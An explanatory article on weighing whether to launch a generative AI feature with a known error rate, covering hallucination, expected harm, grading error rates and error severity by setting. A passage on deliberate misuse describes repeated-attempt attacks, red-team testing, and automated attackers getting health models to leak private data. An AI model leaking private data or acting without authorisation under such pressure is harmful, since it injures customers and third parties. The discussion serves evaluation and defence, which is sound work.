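# Deciding whether to launch a generative AI feature with a known error rate

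## What it means to launch a feature that is known to make errors

A generative AI feature is a part of a product that uses a language or image model to produce something new on request, such as a summary of an email thread, a reply to a customer or a picture for a slide. The company that sells the product often rents the model from a supplier such as OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and builds only the instructions, data connections and screens around it. Every such feature produces some wrong outputs. The team has usually estimated how many from its own tests, so launching means letting people use something the team expects to be wrong some of the time.

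Software companies have always shipped products with known bugs. But a conventional bug tends to give the same wrong result under the same conditions, and an engineer who can reproduce it can usually fix it. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates when asked three times for the birthday of one of the researchers, even though it was told to reply only if it knew. A tester who sees one correct answer therefore can't conclude much about the next one.

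The wrong answers also sound as plausible as the right ones. Cook, in *Evaluating and lowering AI hallucination cost*, calls AI output "plausible by construction". A model might wrongly give Chicago as the capital of Illinois, but it would not give Seattle. The feature can also change without anyone on the team touching it. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for deciding how to deploy language models, lists model updates that silently alter behaviour the team had validated as one cause of failure. An error rate from last month's tests may therefore describe a model that the supplier has since replaced.

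### Why the errors persist

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across a huge body of text. The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that this training favours plausible continuations over true ones, so a model that lacks the answer still produces a fluent one. Such a plausible falsehood is usually called a hallucination. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove that this first stage leads to errors even if the training text contains no falsehoods. Models learn spelling and grammar from patterns that recur throughout the text, but a birthday that appears in a single obituary follows no pattern. In the simplified setting of their proof, if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Later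 training removes many of these errors, but developers mostly compare models by accuracy, which gives a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (OpenAI, 2025) shows the effect on the scores of two older OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. On accuracy alone, o4-mini did better, with 24% of its answers right, but it got 75% wrong and left 1% unanswered. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and only 26% wrong, because it left 52% unanswered.

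Researchers disagree about whether hallucination is inevitable. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) summarises a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid it on all inputs. OpenAI replies that a model can always decline to answer. The dispute is partly about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct answer as hallucination, which would presumably include "I don't know". Both positions have much the same implications for a product team, which can replace some wrong answers with no answer, but a feature that has to answer everything will get some things wrong.

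Newer models have improved on both counts without reaching zero. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests factual knowledge, and its testers have removed questions that had become too easy. In December 2026, the best model on the test was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which answered 79% of the questions correctly. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, meaning that they gave wrong answers to 4% of the questions they failed to get right and partial answers or none to the rest.

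### Expected harm

A team can combine its estimates in one expression:

**expected harm = exposure × error rate × chance the error goes uncaught × loss per uncaught error**

*Exposure* is the number of outputs that reach people in a given period. The *error rate* is the share of outputs that are wrong. It always needs a unit (per sentence, per answer, per document or per user), and exposure has to use the same one. The chance that an error goes uncaught is the probability that neither a person nor an automatic check stops it before it does damage. The loss per uncaught error quantifies *severity*, or how bad the consequence of an error is if nobody catches it.

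Suppose one feature rewrites meeting notes and another tells nurses what dose of a drug to give. Each produces 100,000 outputs a month, 2% of them are wrong, and users miss one error in five. A garbled note wastes a few minutes of someone's time, say $5. Most uncaught dosing errors do no lasting harm, but if one in a hundred seriously injures a patient, at a cost of $250,000, the average cost per uncaught error is $2,500.

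| | Meeting-note rewriter | Drug-dose assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure per month | 100,000 notes | 100,000 answers |
| Error rate | 2% per note | 2% per answer |
| Chance the error goes uncaught | 20% | 20% |
| Loss per uncaught error | $5 | $2,500 |
| Expected harm per month | $2,000 | $1,000,000 |

The dose assistant would need an error rate of 0.004%, or one wrong answer in 25,000, to match the rewriter's expected harm. If its error rate stayed the same but it gave only 1,000 answers a month, a hundredth as many, it would still do five times the rewriter's expected harm. Both features have the same error rate, so that rate isn't enough to decide whether to launch either one.

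Because the expression uses averages, it can mislead when the errors that are hardest to spot are also the worst. A nurse will probably question a dose of fifty tablets but may well miss one that is 50% too large. Doing the multiplication separately for each class of error and adding the results avoids this problem. Abbas and colleagues sum probability times damage in this way, but they include only failures with a defensible price, such as a refund issued by mistake. They leave severe clinical errors out of the sum and instead set a *hard limit* for them, a maximum probability that no benefit may offset. The dose assistant injures four patients a month, so a hospital with a hard limit of one injury a year would have to reject it, however much time it saved the nurses.

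The team also needs to compare the feature's expected harm with the *status-quo baseline*, which is what would happen to the same people and tasks if the team did not launch the feature. Nurses without the assistant look up doses in tables and sometimes misread them, so the baseline includes those misreadings.

### Protections around the model

Few teams launch a model without protections. A *guardrail* is an automatic check or restriction that blocks, changes or redirects an output before it takes effect. In the dose assistant, a guardrail might block any dose above the maximum in the hospital's drug list. The nurse still needs a dose, so the team also has to choose a *fallback*, which is what the user gets when the feature does not answer. This could be a fixed text, an ordinary search, or a person such as the pharmacist on call. *Human review* means that a person checks an output before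 or after it takes effect. *Residual harm* is the harm that the team still expects with guardrails, fallbacks and human review in place. The team can calculate it with the expression for expected harm by estimating all four factors with these protections in place.

*Abstention* means that the system declines to answer because its answer is too likely to be wrong or because an error would do too much harm. *Coverage* is the share of requests that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those answers. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple form of abstention on SimpleQA, in which a model wrote two answers independently, then judged whether they agreed, and the system abstained if they did not. Judging from the published scores for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from about 28% of all questions to 9%, while right answers fell from 71% to 61%. Coverage dropped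 from 99% to about 70%, and selective risk from about 28% to 13%. Whether that is an improvement depends on the fallback. Abbas and colleagues point out that abstention has little downside for the operator, because the unfinished work moves to the user.

### The options

A team can launch the feature for everyone and every task, not launch it, or choose one of many options in between, most of which lower one factor in the expression.

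Teams often limit exposure to errors through a *staged release*, launching to a small share of users first and expanding only when set conditions are met. The early launch also provides evidence about real requests, which tests before launch can only approximate.

An operator can launch the feature for fewer tasks, excluding requests where errors are most frequent or most harmful. Abbas and colleagues describe an assistant that receives three requests in one morning: rewrite a meeting note, state a supplier's current return policy, and carry out an action on a customer's account. The operator could allow the rewriting at once, allow the policy question only if the assistant searches the supplier's latest documents, and leave the account action to staff. In customer support, they would let the assistant draft an explanation of a refund but require a separate check for issuing it.

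Launching with review lowers the chance that an error goes uncaught, but somebody has to spend time checking. Cook suggests weighing the harm an error would do against the effort of checking for it. Both are usually small for a generated picture, which a person can check at a glance. If errors would do serious harm and checking takes a lot of effort, a team has to reduce the harm or the effort before review is of much use.

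The team can also hold the feature back. Apple delayed its overhaul of the voice assistant Siri after showing the new version in public. Apple's executives insisted that the demonstration had used real working software, 9to5Mac reported, and the company said it delayed the feature because it did not yet meet its quality standards. In June 2026 Apple announced the overhaul for that autumn, by then with Google as a partner. Axios criticized the delay in the headline of its article, *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026).

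A team can still withdraw a feature after launch, and this is much easier if they have prepared for it. A *kill switch* is a control that turns the feature off at once without a new software release. *Rollback* means returning to an earlier version of the feature or to the state before it existed. A *rollback criterion* is a condition, written before launch, under which the team must reduce, revert or switch off the feature. Writing it early matters because once the product is live and publicly announced, the team has reasons to explain bad numbers away.

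### Who decides, and when

In most companies, whoever runs the product decides whether to launch, at a review shortly before release when the test results are in. Engineers, lawyers and subject specialists usually advise. The question comes up again whenever the team widens the release, the supplier changes the model or something goes badly wrong. Abbas and colleagues object to letting the operator alone set the terms of the decision, because looser limits and lower estimates of damage both make a launch look more acceptable. They want regulators, independent overseers or the people who bear the risk to help set the limits. At a minimum, they want operators to publish the figures and the reasons for them.

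The Washington Post went through such a review in 2025 for a feature that turned its articles into personalised AI podcasts. Tani (2025) reported in *‘Iterate through’* that between 68% and 84% of the scripts failed the paper's standard in three rounds of internal tests. The internal review concluded that further small changes to the model's instructions were unlikely to help much. The product review team still recommended releasing the tool, labelled as a work in progress, and the chief technology officer and the head of product announced it to staff. Editors protested once it was live, and one wrote, "If we were serious we would pull this tool immediately." TheWrap reported in *Washington Post Stands Behind AI Podcast Plan Despite Staff Outcry* that the Post stood by the launch and described the podcast as a beta.

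A beta label lowers expected harm only if it leads listeners to check the audio against the article or not to listen, and few people seem likely to check a podcast, so the editors' alarm was reasonable. But the failure rate was a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Testers had instructions to fail a script when in doubt, and pass-or-fail marks don't distinguish between the mistakes staff described, which ranged from mispronounced words to fabricated quotes.

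## What an error rate measures and how well it can be known

A team can get very different values for the error rate in the expression for expected harm, even for the same feature, depending on the unit of measurement, what it counts as wrong, who does the grading and which inputs it tests. For example, published error rates for notes drafted by AI scribes, which listen to medical consultations and write up the doctor's notes, range from under 2% to over 90%.

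### Errors per sentence and errors per note

For *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (2025), Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues had a 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 write notes from transcripts of mock consultations. They ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, 450 in total, usually changing the prompt (the model's instructions) between experiments. In one experiment clinicians wrote the notes for comparison, so the total probably includes a few human ones. Two doctors checked each note against its transcript, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. A sentence in the note counted as a hallucination if the transcript didn't support it, and a sentence in the transcript counted as an omission if it was clinically relevant but missing from the note. An error was major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected.

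| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Number found | 191 | 1,712 |
| Share of sentences | 1.47% of 12,999 note sentences | 3.45% of 49,590 transcript sentences |
| Average per note | 0.42 | 3.8 |
| Major errors | 84 (44%) | 286 (17%) |
| Major errors per note | 0.19 | 0.64 |

A doctor signs a whole note, so the rate per note is more useful for a launch decision than the rate per sentence. At an average of 29 sentences per note, 1.47% per sentence works out to 0.42 hallucinations per note. There was about one major hallucination for every five notes, so a doctor who sees 25 patients a day would have four or five to find before signing.

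An average of 0.42 hallucinations per note means that fewer than 42% of notes contain one, because some notes contain several. If hallucinations fell on sentences at random, about 35% of notes would have at least one. If they cluster in certain notes, the share is lower.

The 3.45% omission rate makes omissions look rarer than they are, because its denominator includes every greeting and aside in the conversation, even though no note should include them. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations.

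The 1.47% is also an average over good and bad prompts. One experiment, in which the model extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note, produced more than a quarter of all the hallucinations in the study. Its 25 notes contained 25 major and 29 minor hallucinations, compared with 4 and 5 under an ordinary structured prompt, and major omissions rose from 24 to 47.

A revised prompt also helped. It told the model to record every relevant symptom the doctor had ruled out, always state whether the patient had drug allergies, and keep any quantities the speakers mentioned. Major omissions fell from 24 to 10 and minor ones from 114 to 74. Major hallucinations fell from 4 to 1, which could easily be chance. In a separate series of notes formatted for electronic health records, style rules and stricter headings cut major omissions from 61 to 0, while hallucinations fell only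 from 4 to 3.

The relevant error rate is that of the version the team intends to ship, not the average across these prompts, and in this study it comes from a sample of 25 notes. That sample probably understates the winning prompt's error rate, because Asgari and colleagues compared prompts on the same consultations, and a prompt can win partly by suiting those particular conversations. A team can avoid this bias by measuring the rate on test cases it set aside until it had chosen a version. All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, a company that sells a scribe, so they also had an interest in a low rate.

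### What counts as an error

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 simulated consultations and collected 565 notes. A language model searched each note twelve times for possible errors. Two reviewers, that same model and one from another developer, then checked the 5,898 candidates it had rated important enough. They were told to reject a candidate if they could defensibly do so, and a third model broke ties. This left 618 findings, many of them duplicates, in 177 notes, or 31.3% of all notes. Some notes reported a physical examination during a telephone call. In one, the patient's name was inaudible and the scribe recorded it as "Gemzar", a chemotherapy drug.

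Most of the roughly twentyfold gap between 31.3% and 1.47% comes from the difference in units. Converted to a per-note rate, the hallucination rate in Asgari and colleagues' study is roughly 35% or a little less. The two figures are close partly by luck, since Fox and colleagues also count omissions and leave out many errors that their reviewers considered minor or debatable.

The strictness of the reviewers affects the error rate even when the unit stays the same. Fox and colleagues compared four review standards on 115 of the notes, which had 1,295 candidate errors. The lenient instruction was to keep any problem, even a minor one, that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record.

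| Reviewer and instruction | Candidates upheld | Notes with at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher model, told to reject if defensible | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Gentler model, told to reject if defensible | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a tiebreak | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Harsher model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The first and last rows differ only in the instruction, with the same model, notes and transcripts. Fox and colleagues treat neither 28% nor 97% as the true error rate, which seems right, because the two instructions define an error differently. They sell evaluation tools, so they have a commercial interest in persuading readers that error rates need careful measurement, but they released their prompts and verdicts for others to check.

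Strictness also changes which kinds of errors are counted. A reviewer can check for an invented fact by searching the transcript, and the reviewing models upheld 24.6% of suspected inventions. Deciding whether a missing fact belonged in the note takes judgement, and the models upheld only 6.1% of suspected omissions. As a result, omissions make up 23% of the errors in this study, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits by human reviewers. A team that read only the strict results might focus on invented facts when omissions are the main problem for its users.

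Reasonable people can also disagree about what counts as an invented fact. A patient may describe burning stomach pain and take antacids, and the note may say "likely peptic ulcer disease" though nobody said those words. Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues graded notes from 100 consultations under two rules in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026). When their model grader had to flag anything that the transcript didn't state explicitly, the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it accepted reasonable medical inferences, the rate was 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found. Under the second rule, the grader also had a medical reference database and checked claims against the whole consultation, so the change of rule doesn't explain the entire drop. The grader and the annotators may also have flagged different claims, despite their similar averages. The researchers work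 for a company that sells clinical documentation software, and the looser rule makes such software look better.

For a launch decision, the definition of an error should depend on the harm it could cause. A doctor who wants the scribe to suggest diagnoses won't mind the peptic ulcer, but an insurer auditing what was said in the room might. The team should write down the definition before grading starts, with examples of borderline cases, and count errors separately by severity, since a single rate gives a misspelled name the same weight as a missed allergy.

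### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Even with an agreed definition, graders make mistakes, and the errors they miss rarely balance the right answers they flag. A grader's *sensitivity* is the share of wrong answers it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of right answers it passes. Suppose a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95% grades 2,000 answers, of which 2%, or 40, are wrong. It flags 32 of the wrong answers and 5% of the 1,960 right ones, which is 98. With 130 answers flagged, the team reports an error rate of 6.5%, more than three times the true rate.

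Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

**true error rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

In the example, this is (0.065 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.015 ÷ 0.75, which gives 2%. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes the same formula as the flagged share minus the false-alarm rate, divided by the difference between sensitivity and the false-alarm rate. In this form, the first subtraction removes the false alarms, and the division makes up for the errors that the grader missed.

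This grader overstates the error rate whenever the true rate is below 20% and understates it above that. A feature close to launch usually has a low error rate, so the grader has many right answers to flag by mistake and few wrong ones to miss. But a grader that misses most errors can make a feature look far too good. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a model grader that found only about a fifth of the problem patterns in the work of AI agents handling real transactions. If such a grader never flagged a right answer, a true error rate of 2% would appear as 0.4%. The team can learn almost nothing from a flagged rate near zero unless people have independently checked a sample.

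The correction needs good estimates of sensitivity and specificity. To get them, the team has people grade a sample of the same outputs. Suppose the 95% specificity came from 200 right answers, of which the grader wrongly flagged 10. With a sample that small, the real false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 9%. At 3%, the corrected error rate would be about 4.5%. At 9%, the formula gives a negative number, which means the data are compatible with no errors. Lee and colleagues provide a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty and a method for choosing which outputs people should label. When errors are rare, most of the uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, so people should spend much of their time labeling right answers.

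*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that the correction becomes unstable when sensitivity and specificity add up to little more than 1, because the denominator is then close to zero. Model graders come close to this when checking for omissions. Fox and colleagues summarise tests from a companion paper, *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026). Model graders scored 0.79 to 0.94 at telling notes with added or altered content from clean ones, but only 0.50 to 0.63 for notes with missing content, where 0.5 is chance. Grading with an improved prompt caught 36.9% of notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6.2% of clean ones. Those figures give a denominator of about 0.31, so misestimating the false-alarm rate by one percentage point moves the corrected error rate by roughly three points.

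A team needs to retest its grader whenever it changes the grader's model, prompt or software for reading verdicts. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) treats any such change as creating a new grader. It also reports a grader that passed the paper's checks overall but chose the designated better answer in only 58 of 154 cases on tasks that required following precise instructions. If a feature handles several types of request, the team should measure the grader's sensitivity and specificity for each.

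All of this assumes that human grades are correct, but human graders also disagree. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in notes were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In Fox and colleagues' own check, two clinicians accepted 45 of 46 candidate errors as genuine, including all 13 that the reviewing models had rejected. The models may have rejected too many real errors, or people may tend to say yes when shown an error and asked whether it is real. Having two people grade each output independently, without seeing anyone else's flags, would help show which explanation is right.

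### What a clean test can show

Suppose a feature passes 2,000 independent tests without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n such tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when p is approximately 3/n and smaller when p is higher, so 3/n is the approximate upper limit of the failure rate with 95% confidence. This is the *rule of three*, and for 2,000 tests it gives a limit of about 0.15%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, urged surgeons to remember the rule whenever someone reports a series of operations with no complications.

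For 2,000 clean tests, the upper limit on the error rate is 3/2,000, or 0.15%, which is one failure in 667. A feature that gives 100,000 answers a month could still give 150 wrong ones at that rate. In the drug-dose example, nurses miss one error in five, and one in a hundred of the missed errors injures a patient, so 150 wrong answers a month would mean 0.3 injuries a month, or between three and four a year. To support a hard limit of one injury a year, the hospital would need an error rate below one in 2,400, which would require about 7,200 clean tests.

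Small samples leave much more uncertainty. Asgari and colleagues tested the prompt that produced no major omissions on only 25 notes. The approximation is a little rough for so few notes, but the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 11% for the share of notes with a major omission.

The rule gives an upper limit, which a team shouldn't use as its estimate of the error rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits can backfire in later decision calculations, and recommends using everything the team already knows about the likely rate. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* notes that the pessimism also compounds when someone multiplies several limits. If a team calculates expected harm from upper limits for the error rate, the chance of an error going uncaught, and the loss, the result will be far worse than anything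 it should expect. A team comparing upper limits for a tested feature and an older process could also reject the better one merely because it had fewer tests. It makes more sense to calculate expected harm with best estimates and then check whether the decision would change at the upper limit.

When failures are rare, a clean run (a test with no failures) is also weak evidence that a new version is better than an old one. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how well a clean run of 520 prompts distinguishes a failure rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A system with the higher rate would have a clean run 77% as often as one with the lower rate, so the result only slightly favours the lower rate. If the rates were 1% and 0.5%, the same result would favour the lower one by about fourteen to one.

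The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. Asking 200 questions in ten wordings each produces 2,000 tests, but a model that answers one wording correctly will probably answer most of the others correctly too, so the 2,000 tests provide little more information than 200 independent ones. Repeating a question does help reveal answers that change between attempts. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models sometimes failed on unchanged prompts, at a rate of about 5.5% even with the randomness setting at zero.

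The limit also depends on what share of errors the grader catches. If a grader that catches one error in five flags none of 2,000 answers, the rule gives a limit of 0.15% only for the errors it can catch. The limit on the true error rate is five times higher, 0.75%, assuming the team knows the grader's sensitivity.

### How test inputs differ from live use

These calculations don't help if the test questions are unlike the ones users will send. In Fox and colleagues' study, 43.4% of notes on recorded British primary care consultations contained an error, compared with 28.3% for American ones and between 13.5% and 18.3% for two sets of scenarios the researchers wrote. The overall rate of 31.3% depends on how many of each the study included. A team that knows the error rate for each type of request can partly correct for this by weighting each rate by how often that type occurs in live use.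 For example, a clinic with equal numbers of the British and American kinds of consultation would expect errors in about 36% of notes.

Weighting can't account for conditions that the tests leave out. Real consultations are longer and messier than mock ones. The scribes in Fox and colleagues' study had no patient records, whereas a scribe in a clinic might take the patient's name from the record instead of inventing one. Excluding invented names, sexes and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%. So live rates could be higher or lower than the test rate, and often the team can't tell which. Testers can include difficult conditions on purpose. NEJM Clinician describes a study, led by the US Veterans Health Administration, that tested 11 scribes on five simulated visits. Two visits had accented speech, one had background noise, and in another the patient and clinician wore masks.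 But five visits don't show how often such conditions occur or how much they raise the error rate.

Researchers often test on whatever data is available. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* (Bednarczyk, Reichenpfader and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies published up to June 2024. Half used the same public collection of hospital records, mostly from intensive care, and only two checked their results on outside data. A product team is similarly tempted to test on questions from its own staff, who know what the feature is for and how to phrase a request. A random sample of past customer emails or search queries is usually better, though people may ask an AI things they would never put in an email. Only a sample of live outputs, which a staged release can supply, measures the rate directly.

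Deliberate misuse is harder to test for because attackers, unlike ordinary users, choose their inputs to make the feature fail and can keep trying. If a trick works in 1% of attempts, someone who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and can then post it online for others to copy. The rule of three doesn't apply to these attacks because it assumes that future inputs come from the same source as the tests.

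Kaur argues that the rate of harmful outputs under attack depends on the attacker, the methods used and how the tester scores the results, as well as on the model. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) shows the effect of scoring by using three definitions of failure. The first counts only harmful outputs, the second also counts any failure to refuse, and the third also counts gibberish, so each broader definition can raise the rate but not lower it.

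For the same reason, a failed attack is good evidence of safety only if it would probably have worked on an unsafe system. Kaur gives the example of skilled testers whose attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones. One failed attack by these testers is as strong evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 ordinary test prompts handled without an error are that the failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. Testers who break safe and unsafe systems equally often provide no evidence either way, however high their success rate. A team should therefore report misuse separately from its ordinary error rate, along with who tried to break the feature, how, and how long they had.

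## How the cost of an error depends on its type and setting

The severity of an error depends on its type and setting. In the earlier examples, the patient's injury cost 50,000 times as much as the garbled meeting note. A shop loses some money and goodwill when its chatbot invents a refund policy, but a lawyer's client can lose the case if a chatbot invents a court ruling.

### What makes an error costly

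An error does less harm if somebody can undo it. A shop can refund an overcharge, and the customer loses little except time. A bank may never recover a payment once the recipient has withdrawn the money, and nobody can make a leaked medical record private again.

How easily users notice an error mainly affects the chance that it goes uncaught, which is a separate factor from severity in the expression for expected harm. A team that also rates obvious errors as less severe counts the same advantage twice. But severity does depend on how long an uncaught error stays hidden, because the damage can build up in the meantime. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) records detectability separately from severity when classifying failures of AI systems. It classifies a failure as "silent" if people discover it only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, and 19 of the 36 public incidents in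 its collection were silent. That share is weak evidence about AI failures in general, because many of the incidents come from court documents and regulatory filings, which mostly record failures that did serious harm.

One fault can also affect many people at once. Horizon, the UK Post Office's accounting system, produced false discrepancies that led to the wrongful prosecution of more than 700 people who ran local branches. Horizon was conventional software, but a generative feature can fail in the same way, such as when it relies on an outdated policy document and gives every customer the same wrong answer. Suppose 1,000 customers each lose $20. The direct loss is $20,000 whether the errors are spread over a year or all happen in one afternoon, but a support team that can handle three complaints a day can't handle 1,000 at once. The cost per error then rises with the number of errors,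 so a calculation that assumes a fixed cost will be too low.

A mistake can harm some people much more than others. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) describes a debt-collection call in which someone offers to pay $40 and says that is all they have until Friday. The voice assistant should take the payment if the caller sounds calm, but switch to a hardship review if the caller is sobbing. The words and the transaction are the same in both cases, but taking the money could leave the sobbing caller unable to buy food.

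The harm from an error also depends on whether the system only produces text or can act. A wrong delivery date does harm only if the customer relies on it, and the customer may notice the mistake first. An assistant that can place orders, move money or cancel appointments can act on a mistake before the customer has a chance to notice it.

### Error types in four settings

The same type of error can have very different consequences in different businesses. These are some plausible examples:

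| Type of error | Shopping site | Bank | Law office | Clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Invented discount | Invented interest rate | Invented court ruling | Invented diagnosis |
| Omission | Missing delivery charge | Missing early-repayment fee | Missing filing deadline | Missing drug allergy |
| Unauthorised action | Order the customer never confirmed | Transfer to a fraudster | Document filed without approval | Prescription renewed without review |
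| Disclosure of private data | Another customer's address | Another customer's balance | A client's legal strategy | A patient's diagnosis |
| Harmful content made on request | Fake product reviews | Phishing message in the bank's style | Forged evidence | Forged sick note |

Fabrications in online retail usually cost no more than the purchase price. Bajaj describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a cheaper bereavement fare retroactively. A Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Money could make up for the error, and the passenger discovered it when he tried to claim.

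In a law office, an error can also harm people who never used the tool. In 2023, a New York lawyer filed a brief in *Mata v. Avianca* that cited six cases ChatGPT had invented, and the court imposed sanctions. The lawyer's review missed them because, as Bajaj points out, the invented citations looked just like real ones. Looking them up in a legal database would have easily exposed them.

In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) had a 2023 version of GPT-4 summarise the doctors' notes from 100 past emergency visits in San Francisco. Of the summaries, 42% contained a hallucination and 47% left out something clinically relevant. A senior doctor scored each error's potential for harm from 0 (none) to 7 (death), and only three errors scored 4 or more. The worst, at 6, was a statement that a patient had vertigo,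 probably caused by a stroke, when the actual diagnosis was migraine.

That error came partly from the study's design. The notes had identifying details removed, and the model filled in one of the gaps. It did this 15 times in all, more often than it made any other kind of hallucination in the study. A clinic using complete notes would probably see fewer of these errors.

The other two high-scoring errors were *omissions*. One summary left out that staff had called an emergency stroke alert, and another the measured pressure in a patient's eye. Omissions scored higher on average than hallucinations, 0.67 against 0.42. In Asgari and colleagues' study of AI scribes, however, hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, so a team can't assume that one type is always worse, even within medicine. Omissions are harder for a reader to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong.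 A shopper will see an omitted delivery charge at the checkout, but a lawyer may not learn of an omitted deadline until it has passed.

An *unauthorised action* can look like good service. US guidance on fraud against older people treats a second voice coaching the caller as a warning sign. A bank's assistant that considers only the caller's words would miss that sign and make the payment as requested, and the customer might thank it. A shop can usually cancel a mistaken order before it ships, but a bank has little time to stop a payment.

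*Disclosure of private data* mostly harms someone other than the user who sees it, so the user may have no reason to report it. A leaked address from a shopping site seems less serious than a leaked medical diagnosis, but it can endanger a customer who is hiding from a violent former partner. In health settings, automated attackers that kept changing their approach got models to leak private information in 86% of test scenarios (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2026, *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*). This figure doesn't estimate how often models leak data in ordinary use.

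*Harmful content made on request* differs from the other types of error because the user wanted the output. The user won't correct it or complain, and satisfaction scores may go up. The victims are the people who receive the phishing message or rely on the forged document. A team that learns about errors only from user feedback will miss almost all of these.

### Models with similar error rates but different severity

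A team choosing between two models may want to know whether the one that makes fewer errors also makes fewer serious ones. Wang (2026) tested this in *ERRORQUAKE* on 21 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each model answered 10,000 factual questions in eight subjects, including law, biology and finance. Many of the questions were meant to provoke invented answers, so the models typically got more than half of them wrong.

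Graders scored each answer from 0 to 4 in steps of 0.5. A wrong middle name scores 1, a wrong year for a major event scores 2, and an answer with a wrong central claim scores 3. An invented statute or court case presented with confidence scores 4.

Wang summarises each model's errors with a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes:

**log₁₀(number of errors with severity m or higher) = a − b × m**

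Here *a* reflects the total number of errors, and *b* is how quickly errors become rarer as severity rises. Each extra point of severity makes errors ten times rarer if *b* is 1, but only about three times rarer if *b* is 0.5, so a lower *b* means a larger share of the errors are severe. Of the 210 pairs of models, 85 had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different values of *b* (the 95% confidence intervals for *b* didn't overlap). This count uses scores based on human judgement. With model graders alone, it was 31.

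Wang's main example is a poor one because the values of b don't match the expected numbers of severe errors. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of the questions wrong, and DeepSeek's lower b (0.655, against 1.122) suggests that its errors were much more often severe. But based on the model graders' scores, Wang expects almost the same number of errors of severity 3 or higher per million questions, 4,261 for DeepSeek and 4,260 for Ministral. At 2.5 or higher, DeepSeek has fewer, 11,028 against 18,291. The mismatch is probably because the formula was fitted to different parts of the scale. In the full results, Wang used all of DeepSeek's errors but only those of 2.5 or higher for Ministral.

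Counting severe errors directly gives better evidence. When Wang compared the number of errors rated 3 or above in severity, 58 pairs of models with similar error rates differed by more than chance would explain. For example, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-Next-80B got 61% and 59% of the questions wrong, but Llama made three times as many severe errors. Models with similar error rates can therefore differ in how severe their errors are, even though b is a doubtful way to measure that difference.

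The model graders often disagreed, with an agreement of 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The average of two model graders had a reliability of 0.55, compared with 0.85 for the average of three people on a sample of 519 answers. In a check of 100 answers, the model graders flagged every answer that a person scored 3 or higher, but the person agreed with only 22% of their flags at that level. Wang's absolute counts of severe errors are therefore probably much too high, although the comparison between models may still hold if the graders overstated severity equally for all of them.

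Several checks that Wang had specified in advance also failed. In one, Wang used each model's errors on easy questions to predict how many severe errors it would make on hard ones. Only four of the 21 predictions came within a factor of 1.5, and the rest were too low. A team that extrapolates from small mistakes in easy tests may therefore underestimate the rate of serious ones. In another check, reducing the scale from nine levels to five almost completely changed the ranking of models by b, and many companies use scales with five levels or fewer.

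The study also leaves out proprietary frontier models and models trained to reason at length, so it doesn't show how much severity varies among the models that many product teams would choose today. Its scores measure how wrong an answer is, not how much harm the error would do. An invented statute scores 4 whether it appears in a pub quiz or a court filing, so a team deciding whether to launch has to score the consequences in its own product.

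### When the system acts on a request

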